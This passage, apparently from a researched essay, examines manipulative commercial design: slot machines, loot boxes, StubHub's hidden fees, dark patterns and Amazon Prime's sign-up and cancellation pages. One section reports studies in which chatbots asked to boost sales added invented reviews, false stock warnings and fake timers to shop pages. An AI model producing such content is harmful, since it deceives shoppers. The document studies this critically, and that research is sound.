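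Companies were ready to adopt a practice they thought was deceptive because their competitors would, which is very close to what Hanson and Kysar predicted. The odds are also a kind of shrouded price, since they determine what a spin costs on average. One board member opposed telling customers the odds, partly because doing so would take away the mystery and excitement.

The evidence that near misses keep people playing is less clear. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 41 studies of near misses. Nine found that near misses made people want to continue. Three found that they lengthened sessions, but three others found no effect on how many times people gambled. Later experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* failed to replicate the finding that near misses make people persist. Near misses seem to excite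 players, but manufacturers may have spent decades building in a feature that adds little to revenue.

### Faster play and losses disguised as wins

Replacing handles with buttons made play faster. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) cites an industry analyst's estimate that a player can complete 300 games an hour by pulling a handle and 600 by pressing a button. Experienced gamblers reach 900. Machines that accept banknotes and keep a balance in credits also removed the pauses for feeding in coins. Customers wanted some of this speed. One company made its video poker deal faster to fast players because they had found it too slow, and some of them still complained.

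Some mechanical machines let players bet on the rows above and below the middle one. Video screens then let designers add diagonals, zigzags and extra reels, and games with 20, 50 or 100 lines became common. Suppose a player stakes 20 credits, one on each of 20 lines. One line pays 8 credits and the others pay nothing, so the player has lost 12. Researchers call this a "loss disguised as a win" because the machine still lights up the matching symbols, counts up to 8 in a box marked "win" and plays a chime, much as it would if the player had made money.

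Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011) showed that betting on more lines does not change the percentage of stakes that a slot machine pays back, but greatly increases how often it appears to pay. For *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) used a freedom of information law to get the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, then worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes.

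| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A slot machine shows a winning display on about one in twenty spins when someone plays one line, and about one in three when they play fifteen. With fifteen lines, more than half of those displays appear on spins where the player wins back less than they bet.

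A slot machine that looks cheap can be expensive when players bet on many lines and play fast. Suppose two machines each keep 10 percent of what players bet. On an old machine that takes one 25-cent coin per game, playing 300 games an hour costs $7.50 an hour on average. On a "penny" machine with 20 lines at one cent each, playing 600 games an hour costs an average of $12.

The industry seems to have found this out partly by accident. Schüll says in 99% Invisible's *No Armed Bandit* that casinos used to mock low-value machines. When the 25-cent players started to disappear, researchers went onto the casino floors expecting to find them at dollar machines. The players had instead moved down to 5-cent machines, where they were betting more per game than before. But the designers of multi-line games did understand the disguised losses. One told Schüll that players have the perception of "winning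 all the time, when you're really not", and another said that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

### What players experience

Dixon and colleagues tested whether beginners react to disguised losses as if they were wins. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year and sat them at a real Lobstermania machine with $200 of the researchers' money. The students bet $3.75 a spin over 15 lines, for about 138 spins, while electrodes recorded their heartbeat and skin sweating, a sign of excitement.

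In the 40 students with usable skin readings, disguised losses produced about the same skin response as real wins, and both produced a larger response than plain losses. Heart rate, however, slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss. The students were not risking their own money, and people can be excited by an outcome without mistaking it for a win.

Later experiments asked players to estimate how often they had won. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, people played one session with sound and one without. Pacific Standard's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* reported that they won 28 times on average but guessed 33 without sound and 36 with it. Barton and colleagues found five studies in which players overestimated their wins on games with disguised losses. Evidence for the skin response is weaker, since one of the three studies that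 measured it found no effect. Most of this research comes from Canada, where Dixon's group works, so there has been little independent replication.

Slot machines might mislead players less if their sounds were honest. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) had a simulated machine play a negative sound after every loss, including losses disguised as wins. Players then treated the disguised losses more like losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin. A manufacturer could easily change the sounds, but its machine would then be less pleasant to play than the one beside it.

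Schüll's most committed gamblers knew they would lose, though, so deception cannot explain the heaviest gambling. Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk, had spent whole pay cheques in two-day sessions and cashed in her life insurance. She said she played to stay in a "machine zone where nothing else matters". Others described the same trance, and some resented a jackpot because it interrupted their rhythm. A gambler named Rose trained as a slot machine technician, hoping that understanding the machines would free her from them, but she spent her lunch breaks playing the ones she worked on.

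Better information would do little for Mollie or Rose, because their problem is closer to temptation. Harm is usually harder to prove in such cases, but Mollie said she was growing wiser about her chances and "less able to stop", so it would be difficult to argue that she was simply buying entertainment she valued.

### Who loses the money

*Losses by gambling product and risk status* (State Government of Victoria, 2025) gives the best recent estimate of how much machine revenue comes from people with gambling problems. People in Victoria, Australia, lost A$3.4 billion on gambling machines in 2022–23. Those who met the criteria for problem gambling lost 67 percent of that money, although they made up 0.9 percent of adults and 1.7 percent of people who gambled.

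About 11 percent of adults played the machines, so problem gamblers were at most one machine player in twelve. On average, they each lost more than twenty times as much as other players. Older estimates of their share of gambling revenue, collected by Schüll, range from 30 to 60 percent. Some published figures are higher because they count a wider group. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) gives 90 percent for problem and "at risk" gamblers together, and the same two groups account for 95 percent on Victoria's machines. All these estimates depend on what gamblers report about themselves. The British Gambling Commission's *Casino revenue from problem gamblers* (2022) states that the regulator holds no data on problem gamblers' share of revenue.

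This share affects which designs companies keep. Suppose a new feature makes problem gamblers lose 10 percent more but puts off everyone else, who lose 10 percent less. Of every $100 that Victoria's machines take, the $67 from problem gamblers becomes $73.70 and the other $33 becomes $29.70, so revenue rises by 3.4 percent. In the state's lotteries, where problem gamblers account for only 5 percent of losses, the same feature would cut revenue by 9 percent. A company that looked only at total revenue would keep the feature on its slot machines and drop it from its lottery, even if it didn't know that problem gamblers existed.

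The industry replies that most people gamble without harm. Its US lobby group, the American Gaming Association, holds that addiction resides in people and not in machines, according to the magazine *Risk&Regulation* (2013). The industry is right about most gamblers. In Victoria, more than 98 percent of them did not meet the criteria for problem gambling. But a business can still earn most of its money from the remaining few, and its incentive to design for them is no weaker.

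The Association has a better case on what causes the addiction. Schüll cites studies in which regular players of video machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. But people already in difficulty may prefer machines, and Barton and colleagues note that machines seem to attract more people with depression than other gambling does. In *A Critical Examination of the Link Between Gaming Machines and Gambling-Related Harm*, Blaszczynski (2013) accepts that machines are associated with harm but considers the causal mechanisms unproven. Probably both the machines and prior vulnerability matter, since a machine that offers a new bet every few seconds gives an already vulnerable person more chances to lose control than a weekly lottery does.

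Casinos have preferred remedies that leave the machines unchanged, such as loyalty cards that let gamblers set their own spending limits. A designer quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* called these "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear".

### Online slots and British limits

Online slots use the same multi-line games, but their operators can experiment much faster than casinos, which have to install machines to try out a new design. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges*, a survey of deceptive design on gambling sites, points out that an online operator can run small A/B tests and see directly how a change affects customers' engagement and losses.

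Britain has restricted individual features of online slots. In 2021 the Gambling Commission banned celebratory effects for payouts no larger than the stake, such as the fanfare in the 20-credit example. It also banned automatic play and spins faster than 2.5 seconds. In 2025 the government capped online stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25. These limits still allow heavy losses. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a person could stake £7,200 in an hour under the higher cap, although much of that would be winnings bet again.

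New rules for machines in casinos, betting shops and arcades followed in October 2026. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new machines must offer limits on time and losses, display the player's net position and have no "turbo" features. They must also alert staff in real time, according to Evans (2026), in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory*. Displaying the net position reveals disguised losses, because a player who stakes 20 credits and wins 8 will see that they are 12 down. This will probably help casual players more than people like Rose. The rules exempt existing machines, so the older designs can stay in use.

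In July, Evans (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch* that the Commission is also phasing in financial risk assessments for customers who spend heavily. Because this small group brings in so much of the revenue, the assessments could cost operators far more than changing sound effects would.

### Loot boxes

Video game companies sell something similar called loot boxes, which players buy with real money without knowing what is inside. In the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, for example, players pay to open "weapon cases", which may hold something rare and valuable or something common and worthless. As with a slot machine, the buyer pays for each attempt and cannot predict which one will bring a good result. The psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that rewards on this kind of schedule are very effective at keeping a behaviour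 going.

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have worse gambling problems. An early survey, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, found that this link was stronger than the links earlier research had found between problem gambling and alcohol abuse, drug use or depression. But its participants had chosen to take part in a study about loot boxes, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about them. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about. The link remained, with loot box spending and problem gambling each accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. *Adolescents and loot boxes* found a stronger link among older teenagers, at 12 percent. Those who had bought a loot box in the past month scored more than twice as high for problem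 gambling as those who had not.

Loot boxes might lead people into gambling by getting them used to paying for a chance. But people who already have a gambling problem might buy more loot boxes because they find it hard to control spending on anything that resembles a bet. *Beyond loot boxes* adds that something else could cause both the loot box spending and the gambling problems, and impulsiveness is one candidate. All three explanations predict the same correlation, so a larger survey of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

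To test whether buying loot boxes causes gambling problems, researchers would need to follow gamers who have no such problem and see whether they develop one after they start buying. *Loot box engagement*, a review of the research, found that every study it covered had measured people only once. Even a study over several years could mislead, because impulsiveness might lead a teenager to buy loot boxes at 14 and start gambling at 18 without the one causing the other.

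Game companies have much the same incentive whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. If people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes, a company that tests its boxes for revenue will tend to keep the features that appeal to them. Heavy spending alone does not prove harm, since a well-paid adult may happily spend a lot on a favourite game. Which explanation is right matters more for what regulation can achieve, including the loot-box rules the EU is planning. If loot boxes cause gambling problems, restricting them would prevent new cases. If they mainly attract people who already gamble too much, restricting them would reduce those people's losses on games but leave their gambling problem untreated.

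## Hidden fees and pressure messages in online shops

Online shops can test a new design on their customers within days, but they rarely publish the results. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) uses data from one very large test at StubHub, a US website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events.

### The StubHub experiment

StubHub charged buyers a fee of about 15 percent on top of the seller's price. Since January 2014 it had included this fee in every price on the site. In late August 2015 it randomly chose half of its US visitors and showed them prices without the fee until they reached the checkout page. The other half still saw the full price from the start. The test lasted about ten days and covered several million visitors.

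Visitors who saw the fee late were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket, and they spent 21 percent more on average. Some of them did notice the fee, and only 19 percent of those who reached the final step bought a ticket, compared with 33 percent of visitors who had known the full price from the start. But showing the fee late brought so many more people to the checkout that sales still rose.

Buyers also chose more expensive tickets when the fee appeared late. Suppose one seat is listed at $100 and a better one at $200. With the fee included, they cost $115 and $230, so the better seat costs $115 more, but without the fee the difference looks like $100. After discovering the fee, a buyer could go back and choose a cheaper seat, but fewer than a quarter of late-fee visitors did so. Going back was also tedious, because every other seat again appeared without its fee.

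Buyers who saw the fee late spent 5.4 percent more than buyers who saw it upfront, and they were more likely to choose seats in the first four rows. The 5.4 percent probably understates how far people upgraded, because showing the fee late also drew in less keen buyers, who tend to choose cheaper seats, which lowers the average.

How much this harmed buyers is debatable. StubHub had divided its visitors at random, and those who saw the same full price earlier bought fewer and cheaper tickets. Blake and colleagues suggest that some people are reluctant to give up a seat they have already picked, and that others do not want to search again. Neither reason makes the ticket worth more to them. A critic might still say that the buyers accepted the price, since everyone saw it in full before paying and could leave with a click. A typical buyer also lost less than the 21 percent figure suggests,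 because some of the extra money paid for better seats.

Experience gave buyers only limited protection. Visitors who had been to StubHub at least ten times still spent 15 percent more when the fee was shown late. People who bought a ticket with a late fee were slightly more likely to return to the site than other buyers, although this difference almost disappeared among all users who had logged in before the test.

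Revealing fees late does not always raise sales. In an experiment similar to Blake and colleagues' StubHub study, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout, testing this on more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. More customers started to buy, but enough of them dropped out at checkout to cancel the gain. The results may differ because cinemagoers have usually settled on a film already and have little to upgrade to, whereas StubHub visitors may have spent a while comparing seats.

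### Why StubHub went back to late fees

On 1 September 2015, right after the test, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. It seems to have made this choice knowingly, since it had just measured how late fees affected customers' spending. It also had data from a smaller test in 2012, when it normally showed fees late. In that test, it included the fee in the displayed price for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although with so few matches this could have been chance. StubHub still adopted upfront fees in 2014 and kept them for twenty months.

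Showing fees upfront put StubHub at a disadvantage because Ticketmaster and other sites added theirs at the end. If a seat cost $115 in total on two sites, a fan comparing them would see $115 on StubHub and $100 on the other, and would probably click on the other. The honest hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model loses naive guests in the same way. StubHub posted prominent notices saying that its prices included all fees, but these could only help people who had already come to the site.

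The experiment can't separate this pressure from the effect of late fees on a customer who looks at only one site. Some visitors who saw the full price may have left StubHub and bought a similar seat elsewhere. If so, part of the 14 percent was business won from rivals, which StubHub would lose if every site hid its fees equally well. A law requiring all ticket sites to show full prices would then cost StubHub less than being the only site to show them.

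After StubHub switched to showing fees late in the purchase, sellers listed relatively more front-row seats on the site, where buyers were now more willing to pay for them. The practice therefore benefited some sellers as well as StubHub, which gave the company another reason to keep it. According to Deceptive Design, a website that collects examples of dark patterns, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and countdown timers.

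### How many shops use dark patterns

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and tried to reach the checkout. They used software to group similar pieces of text, then read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns, on 11 percent of the sites, and countdown timers were among the most common types.

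Most of these were pressure messages. The researchers counted 632 warnings of low stock, 393 countdown timers and 313 notices about other shoppers, such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system". Another 169 messages were worded to shame people out of declining an offer, with replies like "No thanks, I hate saving money".

A low-stock warning can be true and useful to shoppers. To find false messages, Mathur and colleagues revisited the sites every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the countdown timers were fake, because they restarted or the offer continued after they ran out. Seventeen shops invented their stock levels. Sixteen lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and the other showed a new random number each time the page loaded.

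Many shops had not designed these messages themselves. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied notices about other shoppers, and found their code on 1,066 of the shops. Several of these companies also sold timers and stock warnings. One supplier, Boost, had a page called "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders. The most widely used supplier, Beeketing, had an app that let shops enter made-up sales, until the e-commerce platform Shopify temporarily removed the app.

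These suppliers make it very easy for shops to do the kind of copying that Alchian described. A shop owner can install a timer in minutes without knowing why it might work, or whether it does. But the supplier knows how the timer is meant to influence customers. Fresh Relevance, for instance, invited shops to play on customers' "fear of missing out".

Other counts are far higher than 11 percent. In 2020, Di Geronimo and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of more than seven per app. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining dark pattern*, the European Commission put the figure at 97 percent for the most popular websites and apps in the EU in 2022.

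The ninefold difference between the figures probably overstates how much dark patterns spread in three years. The higher figures cover the most popular sites and apps, and Mathur and colleagues had already found that popular shops were more likely to use dark patterns. Their program also read only text, so it missed most tricks that depend on colour or layout. The Commission's most common types included ticking boxes in advance, asking the same question repeatedly and giving the company's preferred option a more prominent button, and anyone who counts every oversized "Accept" button will find dark patterns nearly everywhere.

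Studies that examine more pages per site also tend to find dark patterns on more sites. Suppose each page has a 5 percent chance of containing a dark pattern, independently of the others. A researcher would then find at least one on 40 percent of sites by checking 10 pages per site, and on 92 percent by checking 50. Mathur and colleagues looked at no more than five products per shop and did not visit home pages or account pages. They also never completed a purchase, so they could not see offers that appear afterwards.

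The researchers found hidden costs like StubHub's in only five shops, but their study did not cover ticket or travel sites. They confirmed that 183 shops, 1.6 percent of the total, displayed deceptive messages. This is the most reliable figure for outright deception, but it is a minimum because the researchers could not check messages that a shop generated on its own servers. None of these counts measures how many customers bought something they did not want.

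### How well the designs work

A shop could use a dark pattern for years without gaining from it, as slot machine makers may have done with near misses. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) therefore tested whether dark patterns work, using large samples of American adults weighted to resemble the online population. Participants answered questions for about ten minutes, then received an offer of identity-theft protection. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and told them the truth afterwards.

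One experiment offered participants a service in one of three ways. Some could simply accept or decline. Others saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended the "accept" button and replaced "decline" with a vaguer label. The rest saw an aggressive version, which made anyone who tried to decline go through several more screens. People who saw the mild design were more than twice as likely to sign up as those who saw the plain offer, and people who saw the aggressive design were almost four times as likely. The service was the same in all three versions, so a better product cannot explain the extra sign-ups.

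The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not. A company that tests designs only for sign-ups would choose the aggressive design, while one that also tracks complaints or cancellations might choose the mild one. Competition and reputation do less to remove designs that customers don't resent, so mild designs are the more lasting problem. They also worked significantly better on people with less education, who would therefore bear more of the harm.

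In a further experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were particularly effective. Mathur and colleagues, however, most often found low-stock warnings and timers. Shops may be copying these pressure messages because they are visible and easy to install, not because they work best. But the program Mathur and colleagues used searches for text, so it finds a timer much more easily than missing information, and the real mix of techniques may be different.

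The European Commission also ran experiments. Rijo reports that people who saw dark patterns made choices that conflicted with their own stated preferences 47 percent of the time, rising to 51 percent among vulnerable consumers. This is better evidence of harm than a rise in sales because it compares customers' choices with what they said they wanted. The small gap between the two groups also suggests that ordinary consumers are not much safer. However, both sets of experiments were artificial, and people trying to finish a survey may click more carelessly than people spending their own money.

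### Shop pages written by AI

Shop owners can now get dark patterns from a chatbot, without a designer or a supplier like Beeketing. Chatbots can write the code for a web page, a skill they learn partly from existing pages. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product page promoting the shop's own sneaker, and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked ChatGPT twice, in their own words, to get more people to buy the shoe or sign up. The researchers excluded anyone who used leading language, such as asking it to "force" users to sign up.

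Fourteen of the 20 original pages contained no dark pattern. After the two requests for better results, every page had at least one, and the average was five. ChatGPT added invented discounts, customer reviews, limited-time offers and low-stock warnings. It told one participant that a countdown or a message like "Only a few left!" would create a fear of missing out. It gave only one warning in the 20 conversations, advising a participant to handle a pre-ticked box carefully "to avoid negative reactions".

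Some of the invented material may have been placeholder text, since an imaginary shop has no real reviews, and ChatGPT told one participant to replace its text with actual customer feedback if available. A shop owner could still easily publish the page unchanged. Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages, and only four objected to features such as the fake reviews when the researchers asked about morality. Yet 17 also said that the person who had used ChatGPT was responsible for the consequences.

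Krauß and colleagues repeated five of the conversations with two other chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six dark patterns per page, and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced at most two, partly because it did not always make the changes it suggested. Only Claude explicitly warned about ethics and the law, and it did so once.

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as baskets, search boxes and sign-up forms. Newer models have since replaced these four. When the instructions didn't specify whose interests to serve, 52.5 percent of the parts contained a dark pattern. This rose to 68.3 percent when the instructions included business goals such as maximising sales and time on the site. All 72 banners advertising deals had a dark pattern, compared with about one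 in eighteen search boxes.

These percentages depend on a very broad definition of dark patterns. About a fifth were uses of colour, such as a red button to suggest urgency. Another tenth or so were missing information, mostly forms that asked for an email address without a privacy policy, which a real shop might provide elsewhere on the page. The researchers also told the models to imitate real shopping sites and explain their design choices, then used the explanations to help decide what counted as deceptive. A model told to maximise sales will explain a bright button as a way to sell more. Part of the rise from 52.5 to 68.3 percent may therefore reflect a change in the explanations rather than in the pages, especially as most of the additional dark patterns concerned visual presentation or missing information.

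Krauß and colleagues' results are more worrying, even though their study was much smaller, because invented reviews and false stock levels are deceptive on almost any definition. The results also show how a dark pattern can spread without anyone choosing it. The participants asked ChatGPT for more sales, as any shop owner might, and it supplied methods that other shops already used. Nobody had to test whether those methods worked. A shop that later ran A/B tests would keep the profitable ones, and its pages could then become examples for future models.

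Better instructions helped only a little. When Chen and colleagues told two of the models to avoid deceptive designs, the share of parts with a dark pattern fell from 54 to 49 percent. A list of twelve human values, including informed consent and users' economic interests, lowered it to 39 percent. With only 72 parts in each group, the differences between instructions were not statistically significant. Most shop owners would not think to add such a list, so the companies that train the models are better placed to fix the problem. Krauß and colleagues want these companies to treat requests that lead to dark patterns as they already treat requests for help with scams.

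## Amazon Prime and subscriptions that are hard to leave

A shopper who joins a subscription by mistake may pay every month until they notice, whereas a ticket buyer who overlooks a fee pays it only once. Most online subscriptions renew automatically, so the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to another payment. Sellers can exploit this with confusing sign-up pages or a tedious cancellation process, but they can also earn a good deal from customers who simply forget to cancel.

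Amazon Prime is the best-documented case. American members pay $14.99 a month or $139 a year for faster delivery, films and music. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon, and it later added three executives as defendants. The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get customers' informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

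The allegations are in the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), which quotes Amazon's internal documents extensively, although most of the figures in the public version are blacked out. Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington decided a few of the issues in his *Order* (2025) and left the rest to a jury. The two sides settled before the jury gave a verdict. Amazon has always denied breaking the law.

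### Joining Prime

Before October 2022, a shopper without Prime who was buying a kettle from Amazon might first see a page of delivery options, with free delivery through a Prime trial already selected. The next page asked for a payment method and did not mention Prime.

A shopper who picked ordinary delivery then reached a page they could not skip, which Amazon called the Universal Prime Decision Page. A large orange button read something like "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". To decline, the shopper had to find a blue link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The orange button started a free trial of Prime that became a paid membership after 30 days, even if the shopper never bought the kettle. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom of the page, where many phone users would have had to scroll to see them.

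Shoppers who declined found more offers on the final checkout page. One button read "Try Prime FREE for 30 days", with a promise of no commitment beneath it. Prime's price appeared only after the shopper clicked the button and Amazon added Prime to the order. Judge Chun noted that this part of the checkout called Prime "FREE" four times, and that Amazon told shoppers they would save on delivery by joining even when their order already qualified for free delivery.

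Amazon replied that these designs are common online and that shoppers understand them. Its expert witness testified that the layout made people more likely to notice the terms. But familiar designs can also mislead people, because shoppers get used to clicking a bright button to reach the next page. The FTC alleges that Amazon knew by 2018 that some shoppers joined Prime while trying to reach the next page.

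### Leaving Prime

Until 2023, members who wanted to cancel online went through a process that Amazon called "Iliad", the title of Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted at least six clicks to cancel on a computer, compared with one or two to join.

| Page | What the member saw | How to continue cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Account page | A menu that also offered a reminder before the next payment | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership" |
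| Marketing page | The Prime services the member had used, with links to deals, videos and music | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Offer page | Other payment plans, discounts and a warning about losing benefits | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Cancel page | Buttons to get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the renewal date or end it at once | "End Now" or "End on [date]" |

The FTC slightly exaggerated the difficulty of the last page by stressing that only one of its five buttons cancelled the membership immediately. Another, "End on [date]", also stopped future charges, though without a refund for the current period. The earlier pages were more misleading. "End Membership" did not end the membership, and until October 2022 a button on the marketing page labelled "Cancel My Benefits" or something similar only led to the next page. According to the FTC, Amazon staff reported that some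 members left Iliad early because they thought they had finished cancelling. Amazon introduced the label "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, but did not use it in the United States for another year or so.

A company may reasonably ask departing customers whether they would prefer a cheaper plan, and some will change their minds when they see what they are about to lose. Those people would presumably keep using the service. The FTC presented evidence that many members who entered Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. It also presented evidence that these members had not clicked a button to keep their membership and may just have gone to another page.

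Amazon had its own evidence that people could find, understand and complete Iliad, and that other digital subscriptions had similar processes. It also pointed out that members could cancel by phone, email or online chat. The FTC answered that very few did, perhaps because they didn't know they could.

### What Amazon's managers knew

Amazon regularly asked members why they were leaving, and one of the answers was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". The FTC alleges that Amazon's researchers had studied mistaken sign-ups since 2016 and repeatedly asked managers to fix the pages. Staff called the proposed changes "clarity" improvements.

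In 2018 Amazon tested several changes to the Prime sign-up process on a small share of US customers. It replaced "Get FREE two-day shipping" with "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the wording for declining to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Fewer people joined, and Amazon dropped the project.

The researchers then took the problem to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. They and the Prime team wrote in a memo for a June 2019 meeting that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime, raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, but called it "scary". Grandinetti told the Prime team to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups".

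In September 2020 Amazon made clearer sign-up pages standard in the United States, with a proper "No thanks" button, a visible price, and a button for joining that mentioned Prime or the free trial. Membership numbers fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. The FTC alleges that Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, another Prime executive, decided in December to restore the old pages permanently. In a 2021 memorandum, Amazon rejected abrupt changes because of "the shock to business performance". It did not agree to change the pages and Iliad until May 2021, two months after the FTC began investigating.

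The fall in sign-ups does not show exactly how many people had been joining by mistake, because some shoppers who would have enjoyed Prime may have ignored a button that offered only a trial and no longer mentioned a real benefit, "Get FREE two-day shipping." But moving the price out of the small print did not make the offer less attractive. If this change alone reduced sign-ups, some people had been joining without knowing the price or without accepting it. The FTC reports the result of each change separately, but the figures are blacked out.

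Amazon kept the old pages because they brought in more subscribers. It judged the Prime team largely by the number of subscribers, so any change that prevented accidental memberships made the team look worse. The researchers, whom Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations they removed, had no authority over the checkout. According to the FTC, though, staff had told Amazon's managers several times, in writing, why the old pages signed up more people.

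The managers may still have thought that customers would benefit. According to the FTC, Lindsay told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme Prime was and stay. Several Amazon employees testified that few people had joined by mistake. The three executives testified that they did not consider the pages deceptive and that they worked constantly to improve them. Iliad was more clearly deliberate, since its goal, according to an internal document, was to improve Amazon's ability to keep members who tried to cancel.

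### The ruling and the settlement

Judge Chun ruled on 17 September 2025 that ROSCA covers Prime and that Amazon had violated it by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left three questions to the jury because a reasonable jury could have sided with either party: whether Amazon had disclosed the terms clearly, whether customers had consented, and whether cancelling was simple. No court has found that Amazon tricked people into joining Prime.

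The judge also ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon during their time in charge, because they controlled the process and had received repeated reports of the problems. The FTC did not have to prove that either meant to defraud anyone. He left Grandinetti's liability to the jury.

Amazon settled on 25 September, two days after opening arguments. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, which the FTC described as its largest ever for a rule violation, and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers. The law firm Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule* lists the main design changes: Amazon must provide a clearly labelled option to decline Prime, disclose all important terms before it collects payment details, and let people cancel through the same medium they used to join. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over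 Prime Subscriptions* reports that the terms last ten years and that Grandinetti was dismissed from the case. Amazon and the other two executives did not admit wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the company said it worked "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

Fortune (2025) argued that Amazon had got off easily. Prime's subscription fees bring in $25 billion a year, according to the FTC, so the $2.5 billion settlement equals about five weeks of fees. It would be better to compare the settlement with the fees from people who had joined by mistake or failed to cancel, but the public documents do not give that figure. Divided among 35 million customers, the settlement comes to about $71 each, or nearly five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. If none of these customers had wanted Prime,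 Amazon would have collected more from them than it paid in the settlement only if they had subscribed for more than about five months on average. If half had wanted it, the others would have had to pay for about ten months.

Some members paid for a long time. Amazon studied members who complained of joining by mistake and counted how many had already paid once, three times, six times or twelve times, but these results are also blacked out. Amazon also gains more than the fees, because Prime members spend more in its shop than other customers. The practice may well have been profitable even after the cost of the settlement, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

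Amazon started sending refunds in November 2025, beginning with customers who had hardly used Prime. Customers who had used four to nine benefits had to apply by 27 July 2026 and could receive up to $51, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement*. The FTC reports that Amazon had refunded over $845 million by September 2026, just over half of the promised sum. Under a revised order, Amazon will keep sending automatic refunds until April 2027.

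### How inertia pays without tricks

Customers can waste money on a subscription they joined knowingly and could easily leave. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. The clubs recorded every visit, so the economists could compare what each member paid with how often they went.

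Gym members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. They could have paid $12 for a single visit, or $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. Over their membership, they lost an average of $600 by choosing the monthly contract.

Most monthly gym members seem to have been naive about how often they would exercise and how soon they would cancel. In a separate survey, gym members expected to go about nine and a half times a month, more than twice as often as the members in the data went. Monthly members also waited more than two months on average between their last visit and cancelling, which cost them $187. Some may have chosen a monthly membership on purpose, as a sophisticated response to present bias, because a person who has already paid for the month has one less excuse to stay at home.

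The clubs also sold a yearly contract, which was cheaper per month but ended unless the member renewed it. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, but they were 17 percent more likely than yearly members to stay beyond the first year, probably because their contracts renewed automatically.

*Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney, measures this inertia using payment card records for ten popular digital subscription services. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscriber may have to enter the new number to keep the service, and so has to decide whether they still want it. A card's expiry date is unrelated to how much its owner likes the service, so if many more people leave in the month their card is replaced than in other months, they had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted.

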